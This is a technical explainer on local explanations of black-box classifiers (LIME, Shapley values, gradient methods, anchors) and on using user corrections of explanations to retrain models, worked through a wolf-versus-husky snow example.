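# Local explanations of black-box classifiers and how user feedback on them could train the model

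## Classifiers, shortcuts and explanations of single predictions

A local explanation describes why a machine-learning model gave its output for one input. For a spam filter, it might be the few words that sent one email to the junk folder. For a model that reads chest X-rays, it might be a shaded region on one scan. Researchers developed local explanations mainly to help people decide whether to trust a model. But a person who reads an explanation may also see that the model's reason is bad, even when its answer is right, and her objection could be used to train the model. The study of this exchange is called explanatory interactive learning. It draws on explainable AI, which provides methods for generating explanations, and on interactive machine learning, which lets users shape a model during training.

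### What a classifier computes

A classifier is a function that assigns an input to one of several classes. It receives the input as a list of numbers, called features. For a document, the features may be a 1 or a 0 for each word in the vocabulary, showing whether the word occurs. For a photograph, they may be three colour values per pixel, or quantities that an earlier program computed from the pixels. The output is usually a score for each class, scaled to resemble a probability. If "wolf" scores 0.9 and "husky" scores 0.1, the classifier labels the input "wolf".

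Between the features and the score stand the model's parameters, or weights, and training is the business of setting them. A developer collects examples with their correct labels and chooses a training loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the labels. The most common loss for classifiers is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $p(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the score that the model gives to the correct label $y_i$ of example $x_i$. If the correct class gets a score of 0.9, the example adds 0.11 to the sum; if it gets 0.1, the example adds 2.30. The training procedure then nudges the weights, over and over, in whichever direction lowers $L$. The formula contains scores and labels and no term for how the model arrived at a score, and most of the trouble starts there.

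*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, a survey by Weld and Gagan Bansal (2018), distinguishes two ways a model can be inscrutable. A company may offer the model only through an interface, so that the user can submit an image and get a label back but can't inspect anything in between. Or the user may have every parameter and still not understand the model, because a deep neural network has many parameters and combines its inputs in complicated, non-linear ways. Both kinds of model are black-box classifiers.

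In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. They picked the twenty training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On sixty further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. They built in this fault deliberately to see whether people would notice it with the help of explanations.

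The model was a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. Such models are among the easiest classifiers to interpret, but these features came from an early layer of Inception, an image-recognition network from Google, and their weights have no obvious meaning. A user would talk about a patch of snow, and no single weight corresponds to it. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore separate the features a classifier uses from the components an explanation uses to describe the input, such as words or contiguous patches of an image.

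### Shortcuts, and why labels do not remove them

Snow is a shortcut in this classifier, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the intended task. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) instead use the word for the decision rule that relies on such a cue, and they distinguish that rule from others by where it fails. A rule that memorises the training photographs fails on new photographs from the same source, so the usual test on held-out data detects the problem. A rule based on snow passes that test, because the new photographs have the same snow behind the same wolves, and fails only when the source changes.

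In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules sort these pictures perfectly: the object's shape, its location, and the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). People go by shape, but the network went by location, and its accuracy fell to chance once the objects could appear anywhere.

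Shortcuts also occur where nobody has planted them. Geirhos and colleagues report image classifiers that recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach, and a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on those from new hospitals. The detector had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on a well-known collection of newsgroup posts to separate posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It reached 94.0% accuracy on held-out posts, partly by using words such as "Posting", which belongs to the message header; 99% of the training posts that contained it were in the atheism class. On web pages about the same two subjects, its accuracy was 57.3%. A version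 trained after someone had removed many of these cues by hand scored lower on the held-out posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so choosing by held-out accuracy would have favoured the classifier that generalised worse.

More labels can't fix this. Suppose the wolf classifier has just two features, $s$, which is +1 for a snowy background and −1 otherwise, and $a$, which is +1 for an animal with a wolf's build and −1 for one with a husky's. The classifier computes the sum $us + va$, with weights $u$ and $v$, and converts it into a probability of "wolf". In the training data $s$ and $a$ are always equal, so the sum is $(u+v)$ times their common value, and the loss depends only on $u+v$. The weights $u=4$, $v=0$, which use only the snow, and $u=0$, $v=4$, which use only the animal, therefore both give a loss of 0.018 per photograph. A thousand more photographs of the same kind,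 all correctly labelled, would leave these losses equal. But for a husky in the snow, the first pair of weights gives "wolf" a probability of 0.98, and the second gives it 0.02.

Something other than the labels must then determine which rule the model learns. The size of the features is one candidate. Suppose the snow feature takes the values +3 and −3, since snow fills much of the frame. Ordinary training starts both weights at zero and moves each in proportion to its effect on the loss, so it makes $u$ three times as large as $v$. Snow then supplies nine tenths of the sum. The model's architecture matters too. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken the location shortcut with the stars and moons, because it applies the same detectors at every position in an image.

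All this holds only as long as the two cues always appear together. One correctly labelled photograph of a husky in the snow gives the snow rule a loss of 4.02 and the animal rule a loss of 0.018, so the two rules no longer fit equally well. If a developer suspects the snow and can get such photographs, collecting them is probably the simplest repair. But often she does not know what to suspect, or the exceptions are rare. More data does not help much either, since, as Geirhos and colleagues argue, large datasets inherit the regularities of the world that produced them, and cows do mostly stand on grass. A user who can supply only labels cannot point out the problem. When the classifier answers "wolf" for a wolf in the snow, she confirms it and so adds another example that both rules fit.

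### Local and global explanations

Before users can object to the snow, they have to learn that the classifier depends on it. A global explanation describes the behaviour of the whole model. Some models are simple enough to be their own global explanation. Weld and Bansal describe one that Caruana and colleagues trained to predict a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. It adds up 56 terms, each of which covers one feature of the patient or a pair of features and is easiest to read as a graph. In one graph, a history of asthma *lowered* the predicted risk. No physician would believe that, and the likely cause was that asthma patients typically received prompt and aggressive treatment for lung problems. An expert who spots the error can correct it just by setting the asthma term to zero, because the graph shows a part of the model itself.

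This option is rarely available for text and images because they have millions of features. A summary of the whole model that a person could read would leave out most of what the model does. A local explanation covers only one input. Weld and Bansal compare it to a doctor explaining one diagnosis to a patient without reciting everything she knows about medicine. For a photograph of a wolf, a local explanation might outline the three or four patches that raised the score for "wolf" most.

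Explaining a single prediction is simpler than explaining the whole model, but the explanation may not apply to other inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a feature that matters a great deal across the whole model may not matter for a given input, and vice versa. If an accurate explanation of one photograph's classification outlines the snow, then snow affected that classification, but it may not affect others. A user who objects to the use of snow, however, very likely means that it should never affect a classification.

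### From reasons to training

Attempts to teach machines through reasons go back to the 1980s. In *Explanation-Based Generalization*, a term they credit to DeJong, Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986) describe a method in which a program uses rules it already has to prove why an example belongs to a concept, then keeps only the features that the proof used. From one example of a red box resting safely on a blue end table, the method concludes that the box's volume and density matter, as does the fact that the thing below is an end table, but that the colours do not. DeJong and Mooney, in *Explanation-Based Learning*, listed six problems with this framework and offered an alternative, but the approach still needed somebody to write out the rules of the domain beforehand, which nobody can do for photographs of wolves. In the 2000s the reasons came from people. Raghavan, Madani and Jones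 (2006), in *Active Learning with Feedback on Features and Instances*, asked people which features were relevant to a category of text, as well as asking for labels. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, had an annotator highlight the phrases that made a film review positive or negative, arguing that a label alone leaves the learner to work out which of thousands of features were responsible for it. These rationales raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2% on the same number of reviews, though in timing tests most annotators took about twice as long when they had to mark rationales as well. In this work only the people gave reasons. EluciDebug, a system for sorting email, made the exchange two-way for one simple type of classifier by displaying the words behind each decision and letting the user change their weights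 directly. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, regard the work behind EluciDebug as the first framework to build interactive learning explicitly on explanations. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, then extended the idea to classifiers of any type and called it explanatory interactive learning. The conference version, *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso and Kersting, 2019), added the abbreviation XIL.

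Applied to the wolves, the loop that they propose runs in five steps.

1. Predict: the classifier labels a photograph "wolf".
2. Explain: an explanation method produces a reason for that label, say an outline around the snow.
3. Respond: a person checks the label and the reason, and corrects either.
4. Convert: a program turns her response into a training signal, meaning something that changes the loss.
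5. Retrain: the training procedure fits the model again, and the loop returns to the first step with another photograph.

At the third step, Teso and Kersting distinguish three cases. If the label and the reason are both right, the person does nothing. If the label is wrong, she supplies the right one and does not have to address the reason. If the label is right but the reason is wrong, she gives a correction, which is a response that disputes the explanation. In their experiments, she marks the components that the explanation wrongly presents as relevant. The wolf in the snow is an example of this last case, which ordinary labelling gives her no way to report.

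A classifier can use the right part of an image and still get the label wrong, so their scheme's assumption that a wrong label always comes with a wrong reason is doubtful. Ribeiro and colleagues discuss a picture of an acoustic guitar that Inception labelled "electric guitar" because of the fretboard. They say the explanation gives more reason to trust the network, since confusing the two instruments on that evidence is not unreasonable. A user who sees such a case has two separate things to report, that the label is wrong and that the classifier used the right part of the image.

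The fourth step decides whether a correction has any effect. With the pneumonia model, the expert edited the model itself. Here she has marked a picture, and the classifier has no "snow" parameter that anyone could set to zero. Weld and Bansal doubt that there is a general method for translating a change in a simple explanation into a change in the complicated model behind it, because many different changes to the model could correspond to the same change in the explanation. In practice, researchers add training examples or add a term to the loss. CAIPI, the program in which Teso and Kersting implement their loop, adds altered copies of the photograph as training examples. Both methods influence the model only indirectly, so researchers have to test whether it stops relying on the snow.

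The outline around the snow, which the person corrects in the second step, comes from a procedure separate from the classifier. LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a small, readable model to the classifier's predictions on altered versions of one input and takes the reason from that model. Other methods compute something else, so the same outline can mean something different. A user who crosses out the snow is disputing a claim about the classifier, and she needs to know which claim.

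## Feature attributions: LIME, Shapley values and gradients

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output. A display program then highlights the parts with the largest numbers, so an outline around the snow usually stands for a set of numbers. But "contribution" can mean several things. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method makes an assumption about what to compare the input with, and that users rarely see this choice. LIME, Shapley values and gradients can therefore give different numbers for the same patch of snow without any of them being wrong.

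### One photograph and four scores

Suppose that a photograph of a wolf in the snow has just two parts, the animal's shape ($a$) and the snow ($s$), and that someone can remove either part before she submits the picture to the classifier. Each feature is 1 if the part is there and 0 if it is not. The classifier returns these scores for "wolf":

| Version of the photograph | $a$ | $s$ | Score for "wolf" |
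|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Animal only | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Snow only | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Both (the original) | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

The simplest attribution method removes one part of the input and records how much the model's score drops. Without the snow, the score falls from 0.9 to 0.4, so the snow gets 0.5. Without the animal, it falls from 0.9 to 0.7, so the animal gets 0.2. Zeiler and Fergus used a similar method on image networks in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covering portions of an image to find which ones mattered for the classification. The method needs only the model's scores and takes one query for the original input plus one for each part.

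These two drops add up to 0.7, but removing both parts at once lowers the score by 0.8. The features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. Snow adds 0.6 to an empty picture but only 0.5 to a picture that already has the wolf in it. Any method that gives each feature a single number has to either assign the remaining 0.1 to the features or leave it out.

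A photograph's background also has to be replaced with something, perhaps grey pixels, a blur or a patch of grass, and the classifier may well score each replacement differently. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) add in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that a score may drop just because the training data contained nothing like the altered picture. So the 0.4 for "animal only" is the score for a wolf on one particular replacement background.

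### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) uses many altered pictures at once. For photographs, Ribeiro and colleagues use superpixels, which are patches of similar adjacent pixels, as the components of the explanation. For each altered copy, the program randomly picks how many components to keep and which ones, greys out the rest (or, in a document, deletes the words), and queries the classifier. This produces a table like the one above, usually with thousands of rows.

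A copy that has lost most of its patches is a poor guide to how the classifier behaves near the original, so LIME gives it less weight. The weight of a copy $z$ of the original $x$ is

$$\pi_x(z)=\exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $D$ is a distance (Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance for text and ordinary Euclidean distance for images) and the kernel width $\sigma$ determines how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. LIME then fits its small, readable model, called a surrogate, to these scores. The usual surrogate is linear, $g(z')=w_0+\sum_j w_j z'_j$, where $z'_j$ is 1 if the copy keeps component $j$ and 0 if it does not. The fit minimises the weighted squared error

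$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

where $f(z)$ is the classifier's score for the copy. The weights $w_j$ are the attributions. To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues allow at most $K$ of them to differ from zero. They choose the $K$ components with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes small weights to exactly zero, and then fit the weights of those components again by least squares.

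For the wolf, suppose that a copy's weight halves for each missing part, as a simple stand-in for the kernel. The original then has weight 1, the two copies with one part have weight ½ each, and the copy with neither has weight ¼. The animal raises the score by 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 when there is snow and by 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 when there is none. The two pictures with snow have a total weight of 1.5 and the two without have 0.75, so the effect with snow counts twice as much. With weights of this form, the least-squares fit is exactly the resulting average:

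$$w_a=\tfrac{2}{3}(0.2)+\tfrac{1}{3}(0.3)=0.233\qquad\qquad w_s=\tfrac{2}{3}(0.5)+\tfrac{1}{3}(0.6)=0.533$$

The constant $w_0$ is 0.144, which is the surrogate's prediction for the empty picture, where the classifier gives 0.1. For the original, the surrogate predicts 0.91 and the classifier gives 0.9. A linear model can't reproduce an interaction, so some error remains, and the weighting shifts most of it to the copies furthest from the original.

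The animal would have received 0.25 if the weight had not fallen at all, and close to 0.2, the same as from removing the animal alone, if it had fallen very steeply. The kernel width therefore affects the result, and users probably never see its value. The photograph doesn't determine the width, so it has to be chosen some other way. Ribeiro and colleagues tuned it by cross-validation in their experiments.

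Because LIME only needs queries, it works on any classifier, including one that a company offers only through an interface. The explanation can change, however, if the interface returns labels without scores. If "wolf" means a score above 0.5, the four outcomes in the table become 0, 0, 1 and 1. The snow then gets 1 and the animal gets 0, although the animal changed the underlying score by 0.2 or 0.3. The computing time is the number of copies times the time for one prediction, though copies can run in parallel. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 decision trees with 5,000 copies, but around ten minutes for one by the Inception image network.

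The copies are random, so two runs on the same photograph and the same model can give different explanations. Suppose a run draws only three of the four pictures in the table. The fit gives the animal 0.2 if the run misses the empty picture and 0.3 if it misses "snow only". A real run misses nearly all the possible combinations, since fifty superpixels allow about $10^{15}$. Ribeiro and colleagues call their method fairly robust to sampling noise because distant copies count for little. But the later paper *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies several sources of uncertainty in fitting a LIME explanation and argues that nobody should overlook them, and Teso and colleagues warn that the variance from sampling can give an imprecise picture of how the model decides. A user who is correcting the model may therefore object to a patch that the next run would not have highlighted.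 Running LIME several times shows how much the weights vary, and using more copies makes them vary less, but neither removes the dependence on the kernel width.

The components also limit what an explanation can contain. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so no set of present or absent patches can express it.

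### Shapley values

A different way to handle the interaction is to start from the empty picture, add the parts one at a time, and average over every order in which they could arrive. Lloyd Shapley proposed this in 1953 as a way to divide the joint payoff of a game among its players, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko later applied it to the predictions of classifiers. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named their version SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and worked out its relation to LIME. The wolf photograph has only two orders:

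| Order | Credit to the animal | Credit to the snow |
|---|---|---|
| Animal, then snow | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 |
| Snow, then animal | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The averages sum to 0.8, the difference between the original picture's score of 0.9 and the empty picture's score of 0.1. Every order starts at the empty picture and ends at the original, so the credits must add up to that difference. This additivity property is also known as local accuracy, efficiency or completeness. The surrogate's weights of 0.233 and 0.533 lack it, since they sum to 0.767.

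For $M$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all features, $S$ is any group of them that excludes $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's score when only the features in $S$ are present. The fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. With two features it is always ½.

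The main argument for this formula is that, among attributions of the additive form, only Shapley values satisfy three requirements. Lundberg and Lee, who show this, require local accuracy, zero credit for features that are missing from the input, and consistency. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, the feature's attribution must not fall. The result takes $v$ as given, so it determines how to divide up the scores in the table but not how to obtain them.

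Lundberg and Lee also found that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if one drops the limit on the number of components and replaces the proximity kernel with

$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of components that the copy keeps. They call this method Kernel SHAP. The weight is infinite for the original and for the empty picture, which in practice forces the surrogate to match both scores exactly. For the wolf, $w_0$ must then be 0.1 and the two attributions must sum to 0.8. The other two pictures have equal weight and would fit best with 0.3 for the animal and 0.6 for the snow. That is 0.1 too much in total, so least squares takes 0.05 off each and arrives at 0.25 and 0.55.

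This kernel's weights depend little on how close a copy is to the original. For a photograph with 15 patches, a copy that keeps one patch has the same weight as a copy that loses one, and 1,716 times the weight of a copy that keeps seven. LIME's kernel would give the copy with one patch one of the lowest weights. So although a Shapley value explains one input, it depends a good deal on copies that hardly resemble that input.

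Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the score for every subset of features, which means over a million evaluations for 20 features. Researchers therefore sample random orders or random subsets, so the results vary between runs, as LIME's do. According to Sarpong and Commey, the usual choice for an arbitrary model is Kernel SHAP, which only needs to query the model. Faster methods exist for some types of model. For ensembles of decision trees, TreeSHAP uses the trees' structure to calculate exact values in time proportional to the number of trees, times the number of leaves, times the square of the depth. For neural networks, GradientSHAP uses gradients to approximate the values with little computation.

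The choice of baseline, the state that counts as "nothing present", affects the result more than the choice of algorithm often does. In the example the baseline is one empty picture with a score of 0.1. SHAP's usual baseline is the model's average prediction over a set of data, and a feature counts as absent when its value is unknown. The question is how to fill in the unknown value, and it becomes awkward when features go together, as wolves and snow do. Take the snow-only classifier from the previous section, which gives "wolf" 0.98 with snow and 0.02 without. Suppose that half the photographs in the data show a wolf in the snow and half show neither, so that the average prediction is 0.5. There are two ways to proceed:

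- If the program fills in the background from any photograph in the data, independently of the animal, learning that the animal is a wolf leaves the expected score at 0.5. The animal gets 0 and the snow gets 0.48.
- If the program uses only photographs that match the known features, learning that the animal is a wolf implies snow, and the expected score rises to 0.98. The animal and the snow then get 0.24 each.

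Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by matching the known features, but then assume that features are independent to make Kernel SHAP practical. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing and colleagues favour the independent version because the matched version confuses association with causation, while Aas and colleagues object that the independent version evaluates the model on combinations that never occur in the data. The matched version seems wrong for checking whether a classifier relies on the snow. If the model ignored the animal completely, the matched version would still credit the animal with half the result, hiding the fault that the user should correct. The independent version avoids this mistake, but it has to run the model on wolves without snow, which were absent from the training data.

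### Gradients

LIME and Kernel SHAP get by with queries. Someone who has the model itself, and whose model is a smooth enough function, can instead calculate how the score responds to a tiny change in each feature. This is the input gradient, the list of partial derivatives $\partial f/\partial x_i$ of the score with respect to the input features. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to explain the classification of individual images, and credit Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique for Bayesian classifiers. They start from the fact that near a given photograph $x_0$ the score is roughly linear:

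$$f(x)\approx f(x_0)+\sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x_0)\,\bigl(x_i-x_{0,i}\bigr)$$

The gradient therefore plays the same role as the weights of LIME's surrogate, for a neighbourhood so small that no sampling is necessary. It also takes little compute, because backpropagation, the procedure that supplies gradients during training, computes the derivatives for all pixels in one backward pass. For each pixel, Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest absolute value among the three colour channels and draw the result as a saliency map. Taking the absolute value discards the sign, so a bright pixel may count for or against "wolf".

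For the wolf, let $a$ and $s$ take any value between 0 and 1, so that $s=0.5$ means a half-covered background, and suppose that the score is $0.1+0.3a+0.6s-0.1as$. This formula matches all four rows of the table. At the original, where both features are 1, the derivative is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 for the animal and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 for the snow. These equal the drops in score from removing each part only because the formula is linear in each feature. Suppose instead that the score stops rising with snow once it covers half the background, but the four scores in the table stay the same. The Shapley values then stay the same too, but the derivative for the snow is now 0, although removing the snow would still lower the score by 0.5.

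Sundararajan and colleagues regard this as a basic defect of plain gradients, and it can arise just because the classifier is confident. If the classifier turns a sum into a probability, as logistic regression does, the probability flattens out near 1. The snow-only classifier multiplies the snow feature by a weight of 4. For a wolf in the snow, the derivative of the probability with respect to that feature is 0.07. If the weight doubles to 8, the derivative drops to 0.003, so a model that depends more heavily on the snow gets a smaller attribution for it. Taking the derivative of the sum instead avoids this and gives 4 and 8. Simonyan and colleagues use such unconverted class scores. Anyone who compares two gradient explanations should check that both refer to the same kind of output.

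**Integrated Gradients** repairs the flatness by collecting gradients along the way from a baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues define the attribution of feature $i$ as

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $x'$ is the baseline, such as an all-black image, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the input). In practice a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 evenly spaced points, at the cost of one gradient calculation each. For the wolf, with the empty picture as the baseline, both features equal $\alpha$ along the path. The animal gets the average of $0.3-0.1\alpha$, which is 0.25, and the snow gets the average of $0.6-0.1\alpha$, which is 0.55. For the classifier that stops responding at half a background of snow, the attributions are 0.225 and 0.575. The snow has its credit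 back, and both pairs sum to 0.8. That always happens, because adding up the rates of change along a path gives the total change.

The agreement with the Shapley values in the first of these cases is a coincidence of the formula. Sundararajan and colleagues show a clearer difference between Shapley values and Integrated Gradients with the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $x_1=1$ and $x_2=3$, using a baseline of zero. The Shapley calculation gives each feature ½, since neither raises the minimum without the other. Integrated Gradients gives everything to $x_1$, since it is smaller all along the straight path and alone determines the result. The researchers concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective. The Shapley calculation clearly takes more computation. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, adding the pixels in a single order takes 10,000 calls to the network.

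They also argued that Integrated Gradients is the only path-following method that meets a few reasonable requirements. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and give four sets of requirements, each of which only Integrated Gradients satisfies within a stated class of methods. One set consists of linearity, completeness, zero credit for features that the function ignores, and a condition called symmetric monotonicity. As with SHAP, these requirements don't determine the baseline. If the baseline is the wolf without snow, the method gives the snow 0.5 and the animal 0, because only the snow changes along the path. With an all-black baseline, the factor $(x_i-x'_i)$ is zero for every black pixel in the photograph, so those pixels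 get zero credit and the fur of a black wolf can never appear in the explanation, however much the classifier depends on it. Sarpong and Commey list blurred images, average images and averages over many training examples as alternatives, each of which represents absence differently.

**Grad-CAM**, short for Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping, moves the calculation from the pixels to a late layer of the network. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, where the responses of each detector across the picture form a grid called a feature map. In the last convolutional layer the detectors tend to respond to recognisable things, such as parts of objects, and the grid still shows roughly where they are. Grad-CAM first gives each feature map $A^k$ a weight, the average gradient of the class score $y$ over the $Z$ cells of the map.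 It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\qquad\qquad L_{ij}=\max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k\alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Bigr)$$

For example, the layer might have detectors for snow, pointed ears and dog collars, with weights of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.4 for the class "wolf". A cell where only the snow detector responds, with a strength of 2, gets 1.0, and one where only the ear detector responds, with a strength of 3, gets 0.6. A cell where only the collar detector responds, with a strength of 2, would get −0.8, but the last step turns this into 0. On the finished map, evidence against "wolf" therefore looks the same as a cell where no detector responds. Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values because these probably belong to other classes, and they found that maps without this step sometimes highlighted more than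 the desired class.

Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass, so it takes about as much computation as a plain gradient. Its maps are coarse, however. For the networks VGG and AlexNet, the map has only 14 by 14 cells, which the program stretches over the photograph, so the edge of a highlighted region may not follow the edge of the snow. Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from shallower layers of a residual network distinguished classes less well than maps from deeper layers. Averaging the gradient over the whole map also discards information about where a detector matters, so Sarpong and Commey describe a variant, HiResCAM, that omits the averaging. Unlike Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, the cells of a Grad-CAM map do not sum to a difference in scores.

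All gradient methods need access to the model's internal calculations, and Teso and colleagues note that they make sense only for differentiable models with continuous inputs. They are poorly suited to random forests, whose scores change in steps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Words are not continuous, so for text, researchers compute the gradient with respect to the lists of numbers that the network uses to represent them. However, gradients involve no random sampling, and because they are functions of the model's weights, researchers can also build them into a training loss.

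### What a user can read off an attribution

The three calculations on the table of scores give the snow between 0.5 and 0.55:

| Calculation | Animal | Snow | Sum | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one part | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | How far does the score fall if this part goes and the other stays? |
| Linear surrogate | 0.233 | 0.533 | 0.767 | How much does this part add in the best linear imitation, when versions close to the original count most? |
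| Shapley value | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.8 | How much does this part add on average, over all orders of building up the photograph from the empty picture? |

Users can easily mistake a Shapley value for the drop in score from removing a feature. A user who sees a Shapley value of 0.55 for the snow may conclude that the score would have been 0.35 without it, when it would have been 0.4. She needs the drop to know what happens when the snow disappears, and the Shapley values if she wants shares that account for the whole score.

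An attribution supports three kinds of reading, which Teso and Kersting call relevance, polarity and ranking. A nonzero value means that the part contributed, by the method's own measure. But a user who concludes from a blank patch that the classifier ignores it may be wrong. When LIME is limited to one component, it shows the snow and omits the animal, although the animal contributed too. A plain gradient can be zero for a part that matters a great deal, as with the half-covered background.

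A positive weight means that the part of the input raised the score for the class, and a negative weight means that it lowered the score. A saliency map of absolute values omits the sign, and Grad-CAM shows only positive contributions. The sign also depends on the baseline, so snow that counts in favour of "wolf" when the baseline is grey might have no effect when it is white.

Ranking is the most fragile of the three, because it depends on how the program divides the input. Suppose that, with the same classifier and photograph, the program divides the snow into three patches, any one of which is enough for the classifier to register snow. The animal's Shapley value is now 0.225 and each patch's is 0.192, so the animal ranks first. Removing one patch at a time gives each patch a score of exactly 0, because the remaining two are still enough for the classifier to register snow. A user who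 looked only at the top of the list would approve of the explanation, even though most of the prediction's score comes from the snow. To see this, she would need to add up the values of the three patches, which total 0.575.

Shapley values omit much of what a user might want to know, including how the features interact. A second classifier might score 0.1 for the empty picture, 0.1 for the animal only, 0.4 for the snow only and 0.9 for both. Its Shapley values are also 0.25 for the animal and 0.55 for the snow, since the animal adds 0 or 0.5 and the snow adds 0.3 or 0.8. In this classifier, the animal's shape has no effect unless there is snow. A feature's positive and negative contributions can even cancel out. If a classifier gives 1 when exactly one of the two parts is present and 0 otherwise, both Shapley values are 0 for the photograph with both parts, although the score depends entirely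 on these two features.

The same pair of classifiers shows why an attribution is a poor guide to other inputs. For a wolf on bare ground, the first outputs 0.4 and the second outputs 0.1, but a user couldn't predict this difference from their identical explanations of the wolf in the snow. A user also can't tell which property of a highlighted region mattered. In an example from Teso and colleagues, a red sports car is highlighted, and the model may have responded to it being a car, a sports car or red. With the snow, the cue might be its whiteness, its texture or just a bright area at the bottom of the frame, and a correction that addresses one of these could miss the others.

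An attribution also doesn't show whether a reason is good, even if it correctly reports what the model depends on. The snow would get the same 0.55 from a classifier meant to pick out winter photographs, where nobody would object to it. To call it a bad reason, a person has to know that the task was to recognise the animal.

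## Rules, counterfactuals and influential training examples

Two wolf classifiers in the previous section had identical Shapley values, 0.25 for the animal and 0.55 for the snow. But if a score above 0.5 means "wolf", the first classifier outputs "wolf" when only the snow is present, while the second does so only when the animal is present too. A rule can express this difference. Attributions also don't show what would have changed the output or which training data led to it. Counterfactuals address the first question, and influential training examples address the second.

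### Rules

An anchor is a condition on the input that almost guarantees the classifier's answer, whatever the rest of the input contains. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), by the team behind LIME, proposed this kind of explanation because users of linear explanations cannot tell which other inputs an explanation applies to. In "This movie is not bad", the word "not" counts towards a positive review, but a user who assumed the same of "not good" would be wrong. The anchor for "This movie is not bad" is the pair "not" and "bad".

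Like LIME, the method queries the classifier on randomly altered copies of the input $x$. Call their distribution $D$. A rule $A$ has two measures of quality:

$$\mathrm{prec}(A)=\Pr_{z\sim D(\cdot\mid A)}\bigl[f(z)=f(x)\bigr]\qquad\qquad \mathrm{cov}(A)=\Pr_{z\sim D}\bigl[z\text{ satisfies }A\bigr]$$

Precision is the share of copies satisfying the rule that get the same label as the original. Coverage is the share of all copies that satisfy the rule. Suppose that $D$ keeps or removes the animal and the snow with equal probability. For the first wolf classifier, the possible rules are:

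| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | 0.5 | 1 |
| Animal present | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Snow present | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both present | 1 | 0.25 |

The anchor is the rule with the highest coverage among those whose precision reaches a threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. In this example, the anchor is "if there is snow, then 'wolf'". For the second classifier, the snow rule has a precision of only 0.5, so the anchor has to include the animal.

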